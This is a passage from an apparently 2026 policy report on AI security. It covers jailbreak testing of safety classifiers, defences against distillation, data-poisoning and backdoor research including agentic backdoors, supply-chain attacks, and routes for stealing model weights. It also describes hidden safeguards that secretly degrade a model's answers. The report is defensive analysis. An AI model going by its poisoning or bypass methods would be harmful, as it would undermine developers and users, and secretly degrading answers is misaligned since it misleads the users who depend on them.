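That result is now in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the apparent resistance in a model trained on unfiltered data by changing how its weights represent the same calculations. If this is right, the original experiment may have measured how hard the weights were to adjust rather than the benefit of leaving knowledge out. Filtering could still keep a casual user from getting an answer, but a capable model can use the missing knowledge if a user supplies it in the prompt.

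### The case for publishing weights

Meta had published Llama 2, which let Lermen and colleagues measure how cheaply they could remove its safety training. With a closed model, outside researchers can study only what the developer allows, and they can't repeat an experiment after the developer retires the model. Shevlane proposed that researchers send their analysis tools to the developer, which would run them on the private model and return the results. This would help, but the company would still decide who may examine its model and how closely.

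Open weights also let users keep running a model without depending on its provider for access. During the June shutdown, a business that had built its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight, while one using a downloaded open model would have been unaffected. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called the American government's power over access a "kill switch" and said it showed why the European Union needs its own AI.

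Shevlane had anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in a few companies, and gave two replies. First, publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say in how others do, so it doesn't create collective control. Second, a widely available tool may mostly help those who are already powerful, as handcuffs help the police most. Shevlane proposed that governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. That proposal addresses the concerns of an American who distrusts Anthropic better than those of a European, who has no vote in the government that gave the June order.

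Part of the defensive case for open models is that restricted programmes reach too few defenders. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced security tools, but Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, and Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations in September. Public models narrow the gap by handling much everyday security work, though Axios reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates. Someone who runs an open model doesn't have to apply or wait for access, and can examine a confidential system without sending any of it to another company.

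Companies on both sides of this debate have a commercial interest in the outcome. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, while NVIDIA sells chips to people who want to run models themselves. A US government review concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor open models and act as they improved. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the review's conclusion about restrictions is now less persuasive than its recommendation to prepare.

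*Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports open release with safeguards designed for it, and points out that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. But a developer can block a jailbreak of a closed model after discovering it, whereas it cannot fix copies of an open model that strangers have downloaded.

The case for publishing a model's weights is strongest when the model adds little to what people can already download. It is much weaker when the model can do serious damage and has no open equivalent, because a developer that waits can still publish the weights a year later. Waiting mainly disadvantages researchers and small organisations that no access programme has admitted.

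## How well does screening requests and accounts work?

Identity checks stop some attackers from opening an account. Once an attacker has an account, the developer can judge them only by what they send, what the model replies and how they use the account. Developers screen this activity in several layers, because one layer may catch an attacker who gets past another.

### The layers

During training, developers reward a model for refusing forbidden requests. This training works well against people who simply ask, but much less well against jailbreaks. It accounted for nearly all the refusals in OpenAI's Daybreak test.

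Classifiers add a check outside the main model. One may screen the request before the model answers, and another may screen the answer and stop it partway. Someone who has jailbroken the main model must also get past the classifiers. A developer can also retrain a small classifier within days of discovering a new jailbreak, without changing the main model.

Some misuse can't be detected from a single conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might send this prompt, but when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, somebody is probably collecting training data. Account monitoring looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and accounts that become active at the same times.

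Developers then ban the accounts. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of a campaign's start, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Both companies share what they learn with other developers.

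The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommends more screening. It advises developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. It also advises model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to combine their records, because the distillers' software switches to another route when one provider blocks it. The advisory's remaining recommendation, to alter the answers that suspects receive, is much more contentious.

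### Tests against jailbreaks

Testers are most interested in universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every forbidden question in a subject, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. Anthropic aimed the new safeguards it released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 mainly at these jailbreaks.

Anthropic had described the classifiers behind those safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23.7% more computing. Anthropic then invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people spent some 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. The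 average participant spent only about 11 hours, so the total makes the system sound stronger than it was.

A later version evaluates each answer together with the question and sends only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic reported that testers found one high-risk weakness in 1,700 hours, and that the system refused 0.05% of real traffic.

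The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for several developers, measures how long its experts take to jailbreak them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. That is a large improvement, but seven hours is less than a working day, and the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

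In February 2026 the institute published an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and beat the request classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. People had spent thousands of hours attacking such systems by hand with little success. However, the attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries, and the classifiers flagged many of them. The institute concluded that a developer can't reliably stop this attack by judging each conversation separately and needs to monitor traffic in bulk.

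Monitoring one account at a time might not be enough either, because an attacker could spread queries across thousands of accounts, as resellers do to get around quotas.

All these tests cover subjects where developers have put their strongest safeguards, mainly biological and chemical weapons. They provide little evidence about screening for fraud or propaganda, where a forbidden request may look just like a permitted one, as the dating-app studio's did.

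### Why most flags can be wrong

A very accurate classifier can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 99 malicious requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

The result depends heavily on how rare the malicious requests are, as these calculated examples show.

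| Situation, per million requests | Malicious requests caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious, 0.1% false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 malicious, 0.05% false alarms | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| 10,000 malicious, 0.1% false alarms | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 100 malicious, with a second check on flagged requests | 98 | 10 | 91% |

The last row assumes that the second check also catches 99% of malicious requests, wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones it sees, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. The gain in that row is the reason to use a classifier that needs little compute and sends the requests it flags to a more accurate one. In practice the two will share some mistakes, because both tend to flag harmless questions about dangerous viruses, so the real gain is smaller.

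Whether 9% is acceptable depends on how the developer responds to a flag. Refusing 1,000 harmless requests in a million is a minor nuisance for most customers, but banning the account behind each flag would be indefensible, because ten legitimate customers would lose their accounts for every attacker banned.

An average also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Someone who asks Claude for recipes may never see one, while a virologist may see several a day. A service with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% across all traffic could still be almost unusable for a few professions.

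### Evidence from many requests

Several flags on one account are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag. If 0.1% of harmless requests are flagged, a customer who makes 1,000 of them a month will get one false alarm on average. The chance of ten or more in a month would be about one in nine million if false alarms were independent of each other. The virologist's case shows that they aren't, so ten flags are a good reason for a person to review the account, but not enough for software to close it.

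Monitoring can even work when no individual request looks suspicious. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a way to recognise extraction from the overall mix of queries. Their detector turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar queries get similar lists. It then compares a window of 1,500 queries with samples of ordinary traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

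MMD² = average similarity within the ordinary sample + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the window contains ordinary traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Extraction queries increase the result because they resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary traffic. The detector raises an alarm when the result is higher than nearly all the results from comparing ordinary samples with each other, so the defender can set it up without examples of attacks.

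The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows and caught every window made up entirely of extraction queries. It caught 93.7% of windows in which 150 of the 1,500 queries came from an attacker, but 59.0% when 75 did. An older method that scores each query separately caught 70.5% of the windows with 75 attacker queries, but it also wrongly flagged 14.2% of ordinary windows.

When attacks are rare, most of such a detector's alarms can still be false, but it raises far fewer false alarms than a classifier that judges each request separately. If one window in 1,000 is an undiluted attack, then 10,000 windows will produce ten correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so about 25% of the alarms will be correct. A classifier that judged each of the 15 million requests in those windows separately, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would raise about 15,000 false alarms.

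Liu and colleagues built their traffic from research datasets, such as film reviews for the ordinary queries and medical questions or Wikipedia text for the attacks. The two kinds of query are probably easier to tell apart than in real traffic, because distillers mostly want code and agent work, as do many honest customers. Resellers also mix distillation with other customers' requests, and this kind of dilution hurt the detector most. If a window covers many accounts, an alarm doesn't identify the one responsible.

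Stolen accounts pose a different problem because the attacker inherits an honest customer's history. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals used a company's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A ban would have stopped them but also cut off the company whose key they had stolen.

### Defences against distillation

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the best-known figure for these defences, Anthropic's estimate that they cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by 90% to 99%.

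Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to retrieve hidden reasoning. It has also restricted the transfer of reasoning records between models, conversations and accounts, and since August 31 it has stopped new API accounts from editing some earlier parts of a conversation. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that the company considers the system roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons.

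The estimate leaves out distillers who collect only final answers, summaries or an agent's actions, all of which can help train a student model. It presumably also leaves out any that Anthropic hasn't identified, so if some have found a route the company can't see, the figure would fall even though they were still collecting data. Radar Digital adds that Anthropic has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the full set of protections, and doesn't know how long the results will last.

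OpenAI's figure comes from a laboratory test in which six AI models played the attacker. They adapted their approach as they went and saw only what an outside customer would see. Their average success rate at extracting reasoning from earlier requests was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with the defences it had at its release in September, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November with newer defences. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and its defences changed between the two tests, so it is unclear from these results how much each contributed to the improvement.

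A success rate of 0.2% would make large-scale collection very slow. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts over two days in July. If each had been one attempt in the test, a 54.0% success rate would have yielded about 8,600 pieces of hidden reasoning, and a 0.2% rate would have yielded 32. By comparison, DeepSeek trained its Qwen student on about 800,000 examples.

The test does not cover skilled human attackers, or networks of thousands of accounts that share what they learn. Neither the test nor Anthropic's estimate covers people who train models on visible answers. OpenAI also did not publish a false-alarm rate for the test, as 日本時事新聞 points out, which matters because a system that blocked everything would score 0%. Anthropic puts the false-alarm rate of its own classifiers below 0.1%.

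Hiding a model's exact reasoning traces from distillers seems to weaken their copies' hacking skills without coming close to preventing them. OpenAI compared student models trained on exact traces with those trained on summaries, and 日本時事新聞 gives the scores. With the largest allowance of computing for each answer, the student trained on exact traces scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and the one trained on summaries scored 26.2%. On another security test, SEC-bench Pro, the scores were 38.4% and 30.6%. With a small allowance, however, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, at 18.0% compared with 13.6%.

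### Altering the answers that suspects receive

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the data they collect is less useful. A distiller whose account is banned knows at once and opens another, but one who receives slightly spoiled answers may waste weeks and a lot of money on them.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), one of several versions researchers have tried, changes how a model chooses its words so that its reasoning remains useful to the reader, but a "student" model trained on it performs worse. In one setting described in a talk on the paper, the original "teacher" model solved 80% of problems, and the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. The reasoning looked mostly normal but contained oddities, such as fragments of computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker conceded that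 someone training a student could probably filter these out.

The defence in *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) steers suspected extractors towards true but useless information, such as obsolete medical theories, and leaves answers to other questions unchanged. This reduced the copied model's agreement with the original by 6.2% on average, without lowering accuracy for legitimate users. The effect is small, and weaker against attackers who don't base their next question on the previous answer. The experiments also allowed at most 2,000 queries, while real campaigns have used millions.

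Altered answers may not work for long because, according to the agencies' own advisory, the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect defensive countermeasures. A change subtle enough to pass those checks may do little damage to the student model.

The stronger objection to giving suspected users worse answers is that a wrongly suspected customer may put those answers into a product without ever learning why it fails. A customer who is wrongly blocked knows that something has happened and can complain or use another model.

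Anthropic has already provoked this complaint with a different safeguard. Ready (2026) reports in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that the company's documentation for Claude Fable 5 described measures that make the model less effective at building rival frontier models. Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user", unlike its safeguards for hacking, biology and distillation. It expected them to affect 0.03% of developers. Ready, who runs a small travel app and trains some of its models, objected that a customer who gets bad advice can't tell whether Claude was confused or a hidden policy applied.

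That objection seems essentially right to me even if the error rate is low, because users can't trust a tool unless they know when it is working at full capability.

Developers can most easily justify secretly making a model's answers worse when they have evidence about a whole network of accounts and withhold something useful rather than insert errors. The practice is hardest to justify when it is a response to a single classifier's flag.

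### What honest customers pay

Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude replies, in categories where it measures a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital. This makes it more expensive for attackers to probe the safeguards, but it also means that up to 1,000 in every million harmless requests could be billed without being answered. The sums are probably trivial for most customers, but one whose ordinary work resembles extraction would pay repeatedly.

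Besides causing the loss of oversight that O'Shei objects to, protecting hidden reasoning creates problems for software developers. Many agents shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary. OpenAI's newer models discard the reasoning that follows any edited message, so the agent has to redo it, which takes longer, costs more and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation without rewriting it, and offers its own tool for shortening conversations.

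Since November 20, OpenAI's terms have forbidden customers, including those that never use hidden reasoning, to use its models to write training data, grade answers or select examples for a model meant to replace OpenAI's own. Companies that resell direct access need approval in advance. Yet developers also permit and even sell distillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* notes that OpenAI offered it as a service. The Frontier Model Forum says it does not want to discourage authorised distillation, but this may be hard to distinguish from the forbidden kind by traffic alone.

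Banning distillers also means turning away paying customers, though the loss looks bearable. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million requests between May and July 2026 to Alibaba (Cornelißen, 2026, *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden*). At 2,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, as assumed earlier for MiniMax, those answers would have cost about $4.5 million. Losing honest customers who no longer trust the service could easily cost more.

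The effect on privacy is harder to measure. A classifier can check a request without storing it, but a developer that looks for patterns over weeks has to keep some record of what customers sent. Liu and colleagues' detector could store numerical representations instead of the text, but an attacker can often reconstruct short passages from them, as Morris and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Sharing records between companies increases the exposure, especially if they share conversations as well as technical details of banned accounts.

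A complaint posted on the forum Hacker News on November 24, 2026 describes what a false accusation might look like. The anonymous author wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The author said the company trained no models and suspected that its automated tests, which run whenever it changes its AI settings, had caused the alarm.

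None of this is proven. Cornelißen found that the author had not published Anthropic's message or replied to questions, and that Anthropic had not commented publicly by November 26. The accusation could have been correct. Several readers suggested instead that someone had stolen the company's API key, which would explain how real distillation traffic came from an innocent customer's account.

The author's explanation is plausible, because automated tests send many similar requests and store the answers, as a distiller does. Cornelißen advises companies to use separate keys for testing and for their products, and to keep logs so they can explain their traffic if a provider asks. A small company without such logs would find it very hard to prove in 24 hours that it had not trained a model.

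## How can an attacker corrupt a model before its release?

An attacker can introduce a fault into a model before its release through the training data, the weights, or software that the developer takes from others. Screening customers' requests after release can't remove such a fault.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning pretraining data | The ability to publish text that a developer later collects | Plant a backdoor, bias the model's opinions or lower its quality |
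| Poisoning fine-tuning data | A role in writing or supplying the examples | The same, with much less clean data to compete against |
| Tampering with the weights | Permission to change the developer's files, or a way to get people to download an altered copy | Change almost any behaviour |
| Supply-chain attack | Control of a software package, dataset or model that the developer relies on | Steal passwords and data, and perhaps gain the access that the other attacks need |

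A backdoor can come from any of these, and ordinary tests probably won't reveal it.

In 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated tampering by editing an open model, GPT-J, to give a false answer about the first moon landing. It then uploaded the altered model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name much like the original developer's. The altered model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark. Mithril didn't need to break into anything, but it could affect only people who downloaded the wrong copy. Changing the weights on a leading developer's own servers would take an insider or a very successful intruder.

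### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%, to poison a model. Under that assumption, large models would be safer than small ones, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more to reach that percentage.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and randomly placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Half the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. The rest, all in the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice that ratio.

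The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is fairly harmless and can be measured as soon as pretraining ends. Souly and colleagues tested how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

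The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled about 420,000. The last column shows how many an attacker would have needed under the older assumption.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
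| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays fixed as the training set grows, more training data doesn't protect a model. It may even help the attacker, because a developer that collects more of the web gives strangers more places to plant those documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. When they gave a partly trained model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack on Llama.

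The fine-tuning result means that the pattern extends to harmful behaviour. But poisoning fine-tuning data requires much more access than putting text on the web, and Souly and colleagues did not plant comparably harmful behaviour through pretraining. They also did not give their pretrained models the later training that produces an assistant, so the study can't show whether the gibberish backdoor would have reached customers. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for complex behaviour such as writing insecure code.

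### From gibberish to harmful actions

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to filling these gaps. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data for every later stage to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

The backdoor survived. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest, four-billion-parameter model ran the harmful command on 92.7% of test prompts that contained the trigger. The rate was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. Without the trigger, the agents almost never misbehaved, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

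To get the 92.7% figure, Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent misbehaved even once. An agent with an 8% chance of misbehaving on each independent try would do so at least once in 32 tries 93% of the time. The figure also applies to a trigger that can appear in the victim's own request. When the attacker had to plant the trigger in material the agent read, which combines poisoning with indirect prompt injection, the rate for the largest model was 10.5%.

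The result does not extend the 250-document finding to dangerous behaviour. At 0.1%, Hu and colleagues planted about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. They also tried 2,500 short documents, totalling about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used. With this smaller amount, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. That figure is rough because it comes from a single training run with the less effective kind of trigger, but it suggests that causing a harmful action takes much more poison than causing gibberish.

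Other experiments from 2026 had mixed results on whether later training removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after clean preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training, and their backdoor barely changed, from 92.0% to 91.3%. One likely explanation is that the first backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, which the preference training discouraged, while the second involved computer commands, which have little to do with safety training about conversation.

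It also seems to depend on the attacker's aim whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used fine-tuning data to make models favour a chosen person, country or religion. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so here the share mattered. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general loss of quality and found that it roughly follows

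Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a were 1, doubling the share would double the damage. In practice both constants change with the model's size and the length of training.

A plausible reason for the difference is that clean text contradicts a general bias or fault but hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict what the model has learned about the trigger.

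### Getting text into the training data

Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting a developer to include their documents in the training data, not writing enough of them. An attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's website would reach a model's training data. They used saved copies of pages and posted nothing on live sites. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. When they replaced real comments with planted ones, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived an open developer's quality filters. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would reach the training data from about 0.13% of pages.

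At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the final dataset, and most of those pages would have nowhere to comment. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. However, their planted comments averaged under 40 words and the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may well be too few. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of false claims, so planting propaganda this way is more realistic than planting gibberish.

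Even if an attacker corrupts a model, the effect may not last. Comments that favoured one company over its rival shifted a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preferences by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, so in this case fine-tuning removed more of the effect from the larger model.

### How use feeds back into training

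People who use a finished model can also affect the next one. Developers collect ratings of answers and, with some customers' permission, whole conversations. OpenAI trains on conversations from ordinary ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, and in 2025 Anthropic began asking its consumer users to choose whether to allow training on theirs. Both companies exclude business customers' data by default.

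User ratings can change a model in ways nobody intended. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. No attacker was involved in that case, but in *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues (2025) showed experimentally that one user who could only send prompts and rate the answers could teach a model false facts that it later repeated to other users.

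Gmail's "not spam" button has the same weakness, and a cap on each account's contribution would help here too. A developer can also exclude conversations from accounts it has banned. It has no such control over web pages, whose authors are often anonymous.

Outsiders may shape a model through the web without meaning to. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that what training text says about AI affects how a model behaves, and that later training reduces this effect without eliminating it. Models' answers also end up online, where other developers collect them. DeepSeek said this had happened with OpenAI's answers. Draganov and colleagues used one company's model to write innocent-looking answers that passed a hidden preference on to another company's model, so a developer that distils a rival's model could in principle acquire its biases along with its abilities.

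### Supply-chain attacks on AI developers

Attackers have reached several AI companies through software. In July 2025 someone inserted an instruction to delete users' files into a public release of Amazon's Q coding assistant. Amazon blamed an access token with too many permissions and said a syntax error had kept the planted code from running.

The breach at Mercor in March 2026 came through the LiteLLM library. According to VentureBeat, the hackers used login details stolen in an earlier attack on Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. These were online for about 40 minutes and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that malicious LiteLLM releases may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations.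 According to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), Mercor faces at least seven class actions over exposed data that included contractors' biometrics and pictures of their screens.

In May a self-spreading program entered TanStack, a widely used set of web-development libraries, and from there reached two AI developers. It affected two OpenAI employees' devices, according to Apostol's *OpenAI Addresses TanStack NPM Supply-Chain Attack Impact*. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that the attackers reached user data or altered the company's software. OpenAI still had to replace the certificates that prove its Mac apps are genuine, and told Mac users to update the apps by June 12.

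The attack affected one device at the French developer Mistral (2026) and led to the release of tampered versions of the packages that customers use to connect to its models. The tampered versions stayed online for about three hours, and one of them collected passwords from computers that ran it. Mistral found no effect on its own infrastructure.

LiteLLM suffered a second attack in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company had accidentally published a master key in May. It removed the file but did not cancel the key, which an attacker later used to take control of its code. The malicious version had about 49,000 downloads in two hours. Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing which deployed AI models they could run at someone else's expense through stolen Amazon cloud accounts.

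In all these cases the attackers went after passwords, data or users' files, and none of the companies reported a change to a model.

### Has anyone poisoned a released model?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a frontier model before its release. Souly, Graf, Hu and their colleagues all worked with models they had trained or fine-tuned for their experiments. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a good backdoor doesn't activate during testing and a developer that found one might not announce it.

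The closest real example of corrupted training data probably involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publishes millions of articles a year and has few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of its tests. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found a rate of 5% using different questions, and attributed the problem to a shortage of better sources about obscure subjects. Neither result shows that anyone had corrupted the training data, since a chatbot can find the same articles by searching the web while it answers.

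### Finding poison before release

Standard benchmarks do little to reveal that a model has been poisoned. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with 1% of their fine-tuning data poisoned. In the attacker's best configuration, the attack worked more than 70% of the time on 11 of them, while benchmark scores fell by at most one point.

Developers can keep records of where each piece of data or software came from, and rely less on anonymous sources. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page, and comparing copies of the page over time to see what strangers have added. Records also make it easier to remove a source later found to be bad. But they can't show that material from a trusted source is safe. The software company Runtime Verification points out that the malicious TanStack releases carried valid signatures and records of origin because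 the attacker had published them through TanStack's own system.

Filters can remove suspicious text before training. False alarms matter much less here than in screening customers, because a developer that wrongly discards 1% of its web pages loses very little. But the more poisoned documents an attacker plants, the larger the share a filter must catch. In the 250-document study, 100 documents were too few for the attack to work, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped it. If the attacker had planted 2,500, the filter would have had to remove 96%.

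Some poisoned data is very hard for filters to detect. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences, including a reviewing model to which they had explained the attack in full. Neither this model nor filters based on word counts flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they flagged in clean data. In one test, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers when fine-tuned on data that the informed reviewer had filtered, and in 44% when another model had rewritten every example. Models trained on clean data almost never did so. However, the attacker had a large advantage, because every fine-tuning example in the main experiments was poisoned.

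Audits examine the trained model instead. When Draganov and colleagues questioned their biased models directly, a judging model flagged a problem every time, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. The method did much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result is little evidence that an audit would catch a backdoor built to escape notice.

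Anthropic nevertheless considers poisoning somewhat favourable to the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the model. At deployment, the developer commits to its defences first, and attackers can adapt to each one. The defender's advantage in poisoning is smaller if the developer publishes its filters, since an attacker can practise against them. For this reason, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests limiting who inside a company knows about the filters, and having one team try to get poisoned text past another.

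Hu and colleagues expect some poisoned data to get through, so they recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and giving it as few permissions as possible. These measures work equally well against prompt injection, so an operator doesn't have to know whether a dangerous command came from the training data or from a web page the agent read.

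## How could a model be stolen from its developer?

Unlike poisoning, which corrupts a model that its developer keeps using, theft leaves the model unchanged and gives someone else a copy of it or of the knowledge behind it. A thief who takes the weights can run the model almost immediately. One who takes the developer's methods, such as a more efficient way to train, still has to build a model with them. Stolen business data, such as pay records and customers' contact details, won't give a thief a model but may help someone plan a later theft.

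The usual starting point on this subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, which interviewed more than 30 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report concentrates on weights because producing them requires all the expensive parts of model development, namely chips, data and research. It cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra, at a time when running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

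### RAND's 38 routes and five security levels

RAND counted 38 ways an attacker could get at a model's weights. Many are ordinary computer crime, such as using a stolen password or exploiting software that a company hasn't updated. Others rely on people, through bribery, extortion or getting an accomplice hired. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover, as well as model extraction and distillation, because RAND counted imitation as a way of losing a model.

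A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights because an engineer took a bribe or somebody left an extra copy on a badly protected server. RAND therefore defined five security levels by the attacker that each would probably stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the budgets below from the 2024 work. They are the most that one operation of each class might spend.

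| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, and the company's own staff | Ten people, several months; an insider has less money but more access | $1 million |
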